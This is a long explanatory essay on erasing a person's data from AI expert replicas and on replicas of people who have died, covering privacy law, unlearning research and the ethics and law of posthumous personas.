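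If a company trained a model unlawfully, a regulator can fine it, limit the use of the data, or order it to erase part of the dataset. Where partial erasure isn't possible, the regulator can order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, if that is proportionate. Regulators can consider whether retraining would solve the problem and how much it would cost. A company that buys a replica must also make an appropriate check that the builder didn't train it unlawfully, so a buyer of "Ask Ana" should ask where the material came from.

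One conclusion that favours builders is that the GDPR no longer applies to running an unlawfully trained model once the company has made it truly anonymous. The company could still face a penalty for the training, but it would keep the product. This matters little in Ana's case, since a replica under her name can't be anonymous.

The opinion also suggests waiting a reasonable period between collecting a dataset and training on it, so that people can use their rights first. Ana's terms give her 60 days to strike out passages from her transcripts. If the builder trained on day ten, removing a passage she struck out later would mean retraining the model instead of just editing the transcript.

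### California, China and orders to destroy a model

California's privacy act gives a company 45 days to respond to a request for correction or deletion, with a possible extension of another 45. Since January 2025 the act has explicitly recognized that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of outputting it. But the right to deletion covers only information that the business collected from the person making the request. Ana's interviews qualify, but Marek probably couldn't have her comments about him deleted, because they came from her. He could in Europe. The act also excludes much information that people have made public themselves, and lets businesses keep data for some internal uses that the person would expect.

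China's Personal Information Protection Law is closer to the GDPR. Under Article 47, a company must delete personal information without waiting for a request when the information is no longer needed, the person withdraws consent, or the company has broken the law or an agreement. If deletion is technically difficult, the company must stop all processing except storage and security measures. Read literally, this would require a company that can't remove an employee's personal information from a shared fine-tuned model to stop running the model, since every answer uses all the parameters. It is unclear whether Chinese regulators would require this.

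No general US law gives people a right to erasure, but the Federal Trade Commission has sometimes made companies destroy models in settlements. Everalbum ran a photo storage app and used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. Under its 2021 settlement, it had to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts, the numerical representations of faces it had made without consent, and the models developed from users' pictures. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built on data its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

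These settlements are the clearest precedents for treating a model as part of what a company took. They would be hard for Ana to use, because the Commission chooses its own cases, the companies agreed to the terms before a court had tested them, and both cases concerned consumers. The settlements also punished wrongful collection, so if Ana gave valid consent and later changed her mind, she would depend on her contract.

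A case against Amazon shows why a deletion request should list every kind of copy. The US government alleged in 2023 that when parents asked Amazon to delete their children's Alexa recordings, it kept the transcripts. Amazon paid $25 million to settle.

### What deletion means at each layer

| Layer | What deletion means | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | Remove the audio from the master and every working copy, including the interviewer's device and the transcription supplier. | Transcribe the edited files again and search the new text. |
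| Transcripts | Remove the passage, or rewrite it so that nobody can tell who it is about. | Ask a former colleague to guess who it is about. |
| Search index | Delete the stored text, its embedding and its labels, then run the database's clean-up. | Look up the passage by its number, and search for distinctive phrases from it. |
| Skill file | Remove rules that depend on the passage, in the current version and all archived ones. | Search every version, and read the rules that drew on the passage. |
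| Tuned parameters | Delete the adapter, and train a new one from the original general model without the material. | Keep the list of training files for the new adapter. |
| Logs | Delete or redact questions and answers about the person, except those needed for a legal duty or claim. | Search for names, nicknames and job titles. |
| Backups | Let them expire on a fixed date, and repeat the deletion after any restoration. | Restore one to a test machine and see whether the deletion takes effect. |
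| Shared copies | Tell each recipient to delete theirs. | Get written confirmation from each of them. |

Ana's 30 hours of interviews contain about 270,000 words, which the builder has split into 900 passages of 300 words. Marek appears by name in 27 of them, or 3 per cent. A search for "Marek" finds only 21, because the speech-recognition software wrote "Mark" or "Merrick" in the other six. People will also have called him "the new fitter", so someone has to read around each mention. At Ana's speaking rate each passage lasts two minutes, so the 27 passages contain 54 minutes of audio to edit.

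The builder could delete all 27 passages, but they are also Ana's personal data and contain some of her best examples. It is better to remove what Marek did and keep what Ana noticed and did, because people in a small workplace would recognize him even under another name.

The 27 old embeddings must be deleted as well, even though they look like meaningless lists of numbers. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris and colleagues reconstructed 92 per cent of short texts exactly from their embeddings. Many databases at first only hide a deleted entry and remove it later, so the clean-up matters. Builders often let neighbouring passages overlap so that no sentence is cut in half. The passages here don't overlap, but if they did, the same sentence about Marek could be in two entries.

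Suppose the labels show that twelve rules in the skill file drew on those passages. The eleven about pumps can stay, but "double-check anything Marek fitted" has to be deleted. Without labels, the builder would have to regenerate the whole file from the cleaned transcripts. COLLEAGUE.SKILL includes a version manager that can delete old archives, but engineers can also install a generated skill in several different AI agents, and the builder may not be able to reach those copies.

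If the replica has an adapter tuned on Ana's passages, the adapter's parameters may contain some trace of Marek. The builder deletes the adapter and trains another on the cleaned passages, starting from the original general model, so nobody needs to find the trace. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that such tuning is cheap, so expense is no reason to skip it.

To prevent an old backup from restoring Marek's data, the plant needs a record of what to delete again. The 27 passage numbers are enough, without his name. The plant must also tell everyone who received the data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and tell Marek who they are if he asks. If it had published the replica, it would have to take reasonable steps to inform others using the material. These duties don't guarantee that copies disappear. Methuku and Myakala warn that the GDPR may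 not fully deal with a clone that its makers have already distributed widely, and ask whether a hosting company could keep derivative versions after someone deletes their own clone.

Ana's withdrawal involves more files but much less judgement, because the interviews, index, skill file and adapter exist only for her replica and can all be deleted without anyone sorting passages. The plant may keep its own facts and the shared methods, as she agreed when they settled ownership, but it must remove her name from them.

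### Removing one person from a shared model

The builder can delete an adapter that it trained on Ana alone. A model trained on 200 experts at once has no separate part for her that the builder could delete, because later adjustments to the shared parameters depend on earlier ones.

Exact retraining solves this by discarding the tuned model and training a new one on the other 199 experts' material. The new model was never trained on Ana's material, so its removal is not in doubt, but the builder has to repeat almost all the work for one person.

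*Machine Unlearning* (2021), by Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, describes a way to reduce retraining by splitting the training data into groups called shards. In this example the builder puts ten experts in each of 20 shards, trains one adapter per shard and combines the adapters' outputs when a user asks a question. Removing Ana means deleting her shard's adapter and training a new one on the nine remaining experts, which takes about 5 per cent of the original work. The builder can also save copies of a model at stages during training, then restart from just before the removed material came in.

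The arrangement has drawbacks. Every question must go through 20 adapters, and each may be weaker because it has learned from only ten people. It also saves less training if many people leave together. If five randomly chosen experts withdraw, they affect between four and five shards on average, so the builder repeats about 23 per cent of the training. If 20 withdraw, perhaps after a dispute over pay, the builder repeats about 66 per cent. Organising shards by expert also doesn't make it easier to remove someone like Marek. If experts in eight shards had mentioned him, removing him would mean retraining all eight.

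Approximate unlearning adjusts the parameters of the existing model. The builder might train it to predict Ana's passages less well while keeping its performance on everyone else's. Ideally, nobody could then distinguish the result from a model retrained without her passages. In one formal version of this goal, the probability of any outcome may differ between the two by at most a small factor, apart from a tiny chance of failure. Researchers can prove such guarantees for some simple models, but have no practical way to do so for large language models.

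Tests of language models suggest that these methods often hide information without removing it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, took models that had supposedly forgotten a set of facts and retrained them on some of those facts. The models then recovered 88 per cent of their original accuracy on the other facts, so that knowledge must still have been in the parameters.

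Compressing a model can also undo the erasure. Companies often compress models by storing each parameter less precisely, so that they run on cheaper computers. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested erasure methods that try to preserve a model's other abilities. The models retained on average 21 per cent of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and 83 per cent after compression to four bits per parameter. To preserve the other abilities, these methods change each parameter only slightly, and rounding can cancel the change. A builder might therefore erase Ana from its main model, then restore much of the erased knowledge by releasing a compressed version.

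The most encouraging result is in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), where Lee, Foote and colleagues had a model unlearn something and then trained a fresh model on its outputs. The fresh model picked up the behaviour without most of the hidden knowledge. A partial version of the method came close to full retraining in preventing the unlearned knowledge from being recovered, and used 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. This is an improvement, but the experiments were small and covered only languages and arithmetic, and a builder with shards could remove one expert with far less computation.

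On this evidence, a builder shouldn't promise erasure based on approximate unlearning. It can use the technique to reduce harm while it prepares a retrained model. It should also keep named experts in separate adapters or in a retrieval store, so that it never needs approximate unlearning to remove them. None of this removes what the general model learned from Ana's published papers before the builder bought access to the model. Only the company that trained the model can do that, and it would face the same problems on a far larger scale.

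### Reasons to refuse

Engineers may have come to rely on the replica. If a pump fails on the night after Ana withdraws, they will miss its help, and managers may feel that her right has put safety at risk. But Article 17 makes no exception for colleagues' convenience, and if the plant can't run safely without the replica, Ana didn't cause that problem. The plant should move the useful facts into the team's guide while the replica is running. If Ana knows of a specific danger that the guide doesn't cover, she ought to mention it when she withdraws.

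Safety records are a better reason to keep data. After an accident, the plant should keep the log for investigators, lock it away from ordinary users and delete it when the investigation and any claims have ended. The Nowak ruling supports this timing, since the court thought an exam script would normally no longer be needed once nobody could challenge the result.

A regulator choosing a remedy can consider whether it is feasible and proportionate, so the money a builder has spent is relevant. Destroying a model trained on 200 willing experts over one passage about Marek would be harsh. But the expense depends largely on the builder's own choices. If high costs excused a company from erasing data, the companies that had mixed everyone's data together most thoroughly would have the fewest duties.

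Freedom of expression can protect satire and political comment against erasure, much as it protects them against publicity claims. It should also stop Ana from erasing a historian's account of her mistakes in the 2014 shutdown, but it gives little protection to a product that sells invented advice under her name. The public can still read and criticise her papers after "Ask Ana" is erased.

### Checking that the erasure happened

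Asking the replica whether it remembers Ana proves nothing, because a model can answer no and still reveal information about her in response to another question. It can also produce correct details that weren't in its training data. For that reason, Zhang, Das and colleagues argue in a 2024 paper cited by the EDPB that the usual statistical tests can't prove a model was trained on someone's data. They accept a test that uses random markers planted in the data beforehand.

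Before training, a builder could generate 100 random codes, such as "K7-4419-TR", and put one of them in Ana's training material. After the deletion, a tester measures how likely the model is to produce each code. If the model never learned from Ana's material, her code has a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first. If it does rank first, that suggests the model still retains something from her material. Planting several codes would make the evidence stronger.

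The whole check could go like this, with Ana choosing the tester:

1. Before deleting anything, the tester writes 30 questions whose answers appear only in the material that will go. For Marek, one would be who fitted the wrong part.
2. The builder lists every copy at each layer and marks each one as deleted, kept for a stated reason, or due to expire on a stated date.
3. The tester puts the 30 questions to what remains, including any compressed version, and to the general model without Ana's material. If the general model guesses four answers and the remaining system gets five, there is no sign of a leftover. If it gets fifteen, something has survived.
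4. The builder restores a backup on a test machine, and the tester asks the questions again after the deletion list has run.
5. Each supplier and recipient confirms its own deletion in writing, with a date.
6. Ana gets the list, the scores and the confirmations. The tester then deletes the 30 questions, since their answers contain what the plant has just erased.

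## After the expert dies

The rights that Ana and Marek used against her replica belong to living people. Ana's terms also require the plant to switch the replica off when it learns that she has died. Most experts have signed nothing like this, and a stranger can start building a replica of an expert who has died and can no longer refuse.

### The Zhang Xuefeng personas

Zhang Xuefeng advised Chinese students and their parents on which university and subject to choose after the national entrance exam. In 2024, packages associated with his service cost 11,999 and 17,999 yuan, then about $1,700 and $2,500. He died on 24 March 2026. Within weeks, independent developers turned his books, interviews and speeches into skill files that answered in his style. Others fine-tuned models on transcripts of his broadcasts.

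In *His Name, Their Judgment*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) studied how people discussed these personas on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social platform. On 6 September 2026 they ran six searches, opened all 472 resulting posts and kept the 115 that were directly about personas of Zhang. Three days later they collected 917 comments and replies with text from the 53 posts that had comments. A native Chinese speaker read these in context and sorted them into themes. Seven threads supplied most of the comments, so the study is good evidence of the arguments people made but not of how many people agreed with them. It also can't show whether anyone got good advice.

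The fullest account of a family using a persona came from a student's older sibling, whose household knew little about admissions. The sibling bought that year's admissions plans and three years of past records, nearly 600 scanned pages. OpenAI's coding agent Codex extracted the course codes, fees and past admission scores, and used an admissions skill and a Zhang skill to draw up lists of options. The Zhang skill provided ways to approach the decision, such as working backwards from likely jobs and weighing the consequences of a bad choice. The family discovered courses in supply chains and media operations that they had not considered. They compared the options with the student's interests and strengths, and left the final choice to the student.

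This is a good result for the software, but the family did much of the work. The sibling found errors in the extracted data and told other readers to check the tables against the original documents. The questions would also have been just as useful without Zhang's name, in a skill called "choosing a degree".

Another post advertised individual consultations with Zhang at home, aimed at parents who knew little about admissions and disliked expensive agencies. The seller offered to install the software remotely and explain how to use it. The advertisement ended, "I only provide installation services," and left all decisions to the student and parents. Even the researcher who interpreted the posts, who has a background in computer science, found it difficult to judge whether a Zhang skill's recommendations were sound after setting one up for a relative.

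Commenters also asked how the advice would stay current, and one expected it to be out of date within "one or two years". The maker of a fine-tuned model proposed collecting other people's experiences and opinions, rewriting them in Zhang's style and training the model on them. If he did, families would get strangers' views under Zhang's name. Ana had the same problem when Ben's corrections appeared under her name, but she could complain. A dead adviser's persona goes out of date unless somebody updates it, and Shi and DiFranzo point out that living people's choices then shape what he appears to recommend.

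Some commenters defended the personas as free help that Zhang would have approved of. One said opposing them meant opposing families with fewer resources. Others asked how anyone could know he would have agreed, and compared the personas to keeping a dead man at work.

### What the law protects

The GDPR does not apply to the dead (recital 27), but member states may make their own rules, and several have. The table compares these with the rules in four other places. Text-only replicas are the hardest case, as they are for living experts.

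| Place | How long protection lasts | Who may act | Does it cover advice in text alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | No fixed limit | The person named in the dead person's instructions. Otherwise the heirs, who can settle the estate, close accounts and object to further use of the data. | Yes, if the system uses the person's data |
| Italy | No fixed limit | Anyone with an interest of their own, or acting on the dead person's behalf or for family reasons that deserve protection | Yes, on the same condition |
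| Spain | No fixed limit | Relatives, partners, heirs and anyone the person appointed, unless the person forbade it | Yes, on the same condition |
| Denmark | 10 years | The data protection regulator. Relatives' own rights are less clear. | Yes, on the same condition |
| UK | 20 years, for false attribution of a written work | The person's executor or administrator | Only if the operator presents the text as the person's own writing |
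| China | No fixed limit, but relatives must be alive to sue | Spouse, children and parents, or other close relatives if none of these is alive | Probably, if it harms the person's name or reputation |
| California | 70 years | Whoever holds more than half of the inherited rights | Yes, if someone sells it under a name that had commercial value |
| New York | 40 years | Heirs, or beneficiaries under the will | Yes, on the same condition, with wider exceptions |

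The people Ana talked about keep their own rights after she dies. Marek could still ask the plant to erase a story about him from her recordings.

In China, Article 994 of the Civil Code protects a dead person's name, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy and remains. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued guidance on how judges should apply existing law to AI. According to Newsgd's *China's top court issues guidelines for AI disputes, targeting deepfakes, price discrimination*, relatives can seek damages if someone creates or uses a dead person's digital likeness without authorisation and this harms the person's name, image or reputation. Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* notes that claimants must generally prove fault. A provider that receives proper notice of infringing content and fails to act promptly may be liable. CADE's *China’s Supreme People’s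 Court issues AI-generated content guidelines* adds that courts may issue injunctions where the harm could be serious and irreversible.

Zhang's relatives would have a strong claim against a persona that insulted people or sold fake courses in his name. A free, clearly labelled persona that gave sensible advice would be much harder to challenge, because the relatives would have to show damage. They may also be able to use China's Personal Information Protection Law, which lets close relatives ask for a dead person's information to be corrected or deleted for their own legitimate interests, unless the person arranged otherwise. A Beijing Internet Court case listed by China Daily confirms that organisations holding such information must protect the rights attached to it.

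California treats a dead person's name as property. Under section 3344.1 of its Civil Code, reproduced by CounselStack, nobody may use the name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness of a "deceased personality" on products or to sell them without the rights holders' consent. The minimum damages are $750, plus any profits from the use. If Ana had lived there and died without a will, leaving a husband and two children, he would hold half the rights and each child a quarter. Consent requires more than half the rights, so he would need one child's agreement, and the children couldn't license her name without him.

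The family has a claim only if Ana's name had commercial value when she died or gained it because of her death. That is easy to show for Zhang but doubtful for Ana, an engineer known at two plants. The family also can't recover damages for any use before they register their claim with the state.

California's AB 1836, in force since 1 January 2025, added minimum damages of $10,000 for unauthorised digital replicas of the dead. It covers only a realistic voice or visual likeness in an audiovisual work or sound recording, so it does not apply to a text chatbot. The proposed NO FAKES Act would protect voices and likenesses for up to 70 years after death, but it would not cover text chatbots either.

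New York's law applies only to people who lived in the state and died on or after 29 May 2021 (Ochoa, *New York’s New Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law Comes Into Effect*). Its rules on digital replicas protect only performers, meaning people who regularly acted, sang, danced or played an instrument for a living. Amendments that took effect on 11 December 2025 made those rules stricter by removing a defence for producers who printed a clear disclaimer (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the civil rights law*, 2025), but did not extend them to experts. An expert's heirs can rely only on the general rule against using the expert's name on products or to sell them. That rule exempts works of "educational or newsworthy value", and the seller of an advice bot would claim this exemption.

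Whether heirs have any claim can depend on where the expert lived at death. In 2012 a US appeals court ruled against the company that claimed Marilyn Monroe's publicity rights, because her estate had long maintained that she lived in New York when she died, and New York then recognised no such rights after death.

### Whether the dead can be wronged

These laws mostly protect families and the commercial value of names. Whether Zhang himself can be wronged is an older question. The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because while we exist death has not come, and when it has come we no longer exist. If he is right, publishing a persona of Zhang did not harm him, since he no longer existed. It could still hurt his family and mislead parents, so an Epicurean can object to most bad personas without appealing to the interests of the dead.

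The American philosopher Joel Feinberg defended the opposite view in *Harm to Others* (1984). He thought that to harm people is to set back their interests, and that an interest is a stake in how things turn out, not a feeling about it. He imagined a woman who spends thirty years building an institution that collapses a month before she dies. Her friends hide the news, and she dies content. Many people would say that something bad happened to her even though she never knew. Feinberg then moved the collapse to a month after her death. She is just as unaware of it, so if ignorance didn't protect her from harm in the first case, it is hard to see why it would in the second.

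An Epicurean can answer that in the first case the woman was still alive to be harmed by the collapse. George Pitcher addressed this objection in *The Misfortunes of the Dead* (1984), and Feinberg adopted his solution. Pitcher argues that the later collapse harms the living woman, not her corpse. It doesn't change her life retroactively, but it makes it true that she was spending those years on something that would fail. Similarly, if the world ended during the next president's term, the current president would already be the second-to-last, although nobody could know it.

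Critics find this argument too weak. Being the second-to-last president does the president no harm, and a fact about the future may not harm the woman either. The philosopher Joan Callahan argued that our sense of having wronged the dead comes from other convictions, such as that heirs deserve what they were left or that the dead person's project was worth supporting. Ernest Partridge argued that the living have their own reason to respect the wishes of the dead, because they want others to respect their wishes after they die. A retiring engineer will speak more freely to an interviewer if she has seen the plant keep its promises to colleagues who have died.

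Feinberg's view is more appealing, because most people who make a will care about what happens after they die, not only about feeling reassured now. But a replica isn't automatically wrong on this view. If Zhang wanted ordinary families to have good advice, an accurate free persona might further his interests, while a careless one might harm them. His defenders and critics on Xiaohongshu both appealed to his wishes, but neither side could prove its case without instructions from him.

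The needs of the living can also outweigh a dead person's wishes. Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his unpublished manuscripts, but Brod published them, and few readers of *The Trial* wish he had obeyed. A replica of Zhang is different, because *The Trial* had no substitute and Kafka had written it himself. Families who need help with admissions can use a tool that applies Zhang's published methods, cites him and answers under its own name. The strongest argument for using his name is that it would help them find the tool. But the name attracts them because they trust his judgement, and the persona contains less of that judgement as other people update it.

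### When the person left no instructions

The law usually leaves these decisions to heirs, who knew the person and suffer most from a bad imitation. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025) reports that after fans made an unauthorised AI video of the late Chinese singer Qiao Renliang, his parents said it "exposed scars". It seems right that parents in their position should be able to have such a video removed.

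The power to create new words for the dead is harder to defend. In 2025 the family of Christopher Pelkey, the victim of a road-rage killing in Arizona, made an avatar of him that addressed his killer in court and spoke of forgiveness. The judge praised it. His family may have judged his character correctly, but the court heard a statement he never made. Kozlovski and Makhortykh ask what would happen if relatives used a duplicate to promote a political cause the dead person had opposed. Relatives may also lack the expert's competence. Ana's children know her well but can't say whether she would have replaced a particular bearing.

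Employers have the records and money to build a replica of a dead expert, and a reason to do it. In early 2024 the Chinese AI company SenseTime had a digital clone of its founder, Tang Xiao'ou, give a speech at its annual meeting. Tang had died in December 2023, and the company had trained the clone on his voice and video recordings. The clone may please people who miss him, but an employer that gains from a replica is a poor judge of whether the dead person would have wanted one. Ana's employer can keep her rules in the team's guide without her name, which meets most of its needs.

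The public has a good claim to an expert's published ideas and to writing history and satire about the expert. But it can't give permission for a replica, because it has no procedure for doing so. In practice, whoever publishes first decides, which is roughly what happened with Zhang.

If an expert never agreed to a replica that gives strangers new advice under their name, the best default is that nobody may authorise one after the expert dies. Spitale and Germani report that the ethicists Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska would accept permission from the next of kin where the person never gave any. This makes more sense for a private chatbot used by one mourner who knows whom it imitates and how well. Joshua Barbeau, for example, used old messages to simulate his dead fiancée, Jessica Pereira, and talked to the simulation himself. A stranger who asks a replica which degree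 to choose or how to repair a pump relies on the answer being right. An expert's heirs should be able to stop a replica and to license archives and quotations, but not to authorise new professional advice. This would prevent replicas of experts who would have agreed but died suddenly, unless they had already signed a page giving permission.

### Answers recorded in life

These questions are much easier when the person has already answered them, as in interactive Holocaust testimonies. The survivor Pinchas Gutter recorded his answers so that future visitors could question him. Inge Auerbacher, another survivor, did the same for *Tell Me, Inge*, a project by the technology companies StoryFile and Meta. The software selects from recorded answers, so the survivor's death doesn't change what visitors hear.

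The software can still mishear a question and play a true answer to a different one, but it can't invent a memory, which matters especially for testimony about genocide. Kozlovski and Makhortykh describe how courts and historians after the war often treated survivors' accounts as less reliable than documents, until the trial of Adolf Eichmann in 1961 gave the accounts equal standing. If a generative version of a survivor made up the name of a guard, Holocaust deniers could point to a real error.

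Unlike Auerbacher's testimony about what she saw as a child, professional advice can go out of date. The right way to repair a pump changes when the plant buys a new one. Recorded answers are therefore a good way to keep Ana's account of why the north line was modified in 2014, but a poor way to keep her advice on equipment in daily use.

### Whether consent is enough

Michael Bommer, a German man with terminal cancer, clearly consented to an AI replica of himself. He recorded 300 phrases so that the company Eternos could synthesise his voice, and he answered questions about his life and opinions. *Beloved Afterlives* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) uses his case to argue that consent settles who may create a replica but not what happens to it afterwards. His replica depended on a company and on language models that could change after his death. According to a German report, the replica would belong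 to his wife, who could delete it. She wasn't sure she would want to use it.

The paper also reports an audit of the public pages of 93 services, including chatbots of the dead, memorial pages, pet memorials and voice-cloning tools. In 82 of them, information about who had authority to create a representation was missing or vague. Fifty-three services relied on the word of the person uploading the material. Eighty-two gave little guidance on how to object, and 77 were unclear about deletion or export. Only 15 offered a clear way to export the material.

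Shi and DiFranzo want services to record who authorised a replica and on what basis. They would also give "affected-party standing" to people such as relatives and anyone whose messages the replica uses. The service would have to review their objections and explain its decisions, but an objection would not be an automatic veto.

The audit supports a narrower claim than the argument does. One person did the main coding, mostly from pages in English. The researchers did not create accounts or test a deletion request, so some services may handle disputes well in private. But the audit shows that a brother or former colleague would usually struggle to find out how to object, which is a serious fault in a product that concerns them.

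Defenders of consent have a good reply, and John Danaher and Sven Nyholm gave most of it in 2024. Their conditions for a permissible duplicate include consent to its continued use, transparency and steps against harm. On this view, many replicas of the dead are troubling because the consent was too vague. A careful person could decide in advance whether the replica may be moved to new models, who inherits it and what happens if the company closes.

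This reply works until something happens that the person did not foresee. Danaher and Nyholm require fresh consent for a planned change, and the dead can't give it. Daniel Dennett agreed to the model of his writing, but since his death in 2024 nobody can ask him about a better one. So the person's consent should set the outer limits, and someone living should have the power to enforce them. Other people's objections should count according to how the replica affects them. If Ana's brother finds it distressing, the plant should never show it to him or use it at a memorial event, but his distress shouldn't override her wish that the engineers have it for a few months.

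### Ana's instructions

Suppose Ana never withdrew. Her terms switch the replica off at her death unless she has signed separate instructions, and doing nothing is a perfectly good choice. If she wants to give the engineers some time to adjust, she could sign this:

> When the plant learns that I have died, the replica must stop composing answers. For six months after my death, engineers at the two plants may still look up answers that I approved while I was alive, in the words I approved, with the date of approval and a notice that I have died. Nobody may add to these answers or reword them, but the engineer on duty may remove any that have become unsafe. Lena, who worked with me and has retired, may shorten this period or end it at any time without giving a reason, but she may not allow new uses. If she can't act, my son Tomas will, and if neither can, the lookup stops. Nobody, including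 Lena and my family, may extend or renew it. When the lookup ends, the plant deletes everything listed in our agreement and sends Lena the list, with anything that remains. If the plant or the software supplier is sold, closes or stops supporting the system, the lookup ends that day, and my recordings and approved answers may not be part of the sale. I do not agree to any other replica of me after my death, paid or free, in text, voice or image. People may quote my papers, criticise them and use my methods under their own names.

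The first paragraph turns the replica into something close to an interactive testimony. Under Ana's original terms, she approves 100 answers before launch and reviews 20 more each month, so after 14 months the lookup could hold up to 380 answers, plus any she had approved after an engineer flagged them. The lookup won't answer many questions, but an engineer who finds nothing will ask a colleague, which is better than relying on a guess that Ana can no longer correct. A replica becomes less useful anyway as the equipment changes, so little is lost by limiting it to six months.

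Lena should not work for the plant or earn anything from the replica. She can only say no, so nobody gains by pressuring her to allow more. She needs a copy of the instructions, the name of the engineer who can switch the system off, and a small fee for her time. Somebody must also tell the plant that Ana has died. Her family will probably write to the pension office first, so that office should know whom to call.

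Ana should put the instructions in her contract with her employer rather than rely on her will, which her family might not read until weeks after the funeral. The will should still mention her name and likeness, because in California and New York a clause that leaves "everything else" to a cousin also gives the cousin the rights to them. In Spain, she can forbid relatives to request her data, and in France she can name someone to carry out her wishes about it.

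The last paragraph of the instructions won't stop a determined stranger, but it would give Ana's family a clear answer to anyone who claims she would have approved. Zhang's relatives could have used such an answer. The paragraph might do more in China, where, according to Zhao, the court's guidance generally allows developers to train, within a reasonable scope, on information that people have made public, unless those people have expressly objected. An objection Ana signed while she was alive would be strong evidence. Legal scholar Edina Harbinja and her colleagues have proposed making such refusals enforceable through a "do not bot me" clause.

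Ana should not depend on the sale clause alone. If her employer went bankrupt, the administrator would look for anything a buyer might want, as happened with the emails of Spirit Airlines' staff. US courts often refuse to enforce a term that ends a contract only because one side has become insolvent. The six-month limit is more likely to be enforced because it doesn't depend on insolvency. The ownership agreement also protects Ana, because she keeps the copyright in her answers and licenses them only for a fixed term, and a buyer can't acquire more rights than the plant had. A supplier could still close without warning and leave the plant without the system, so the plant should keep its own dated copy of the approved answers and delete it on the same day as the rest.
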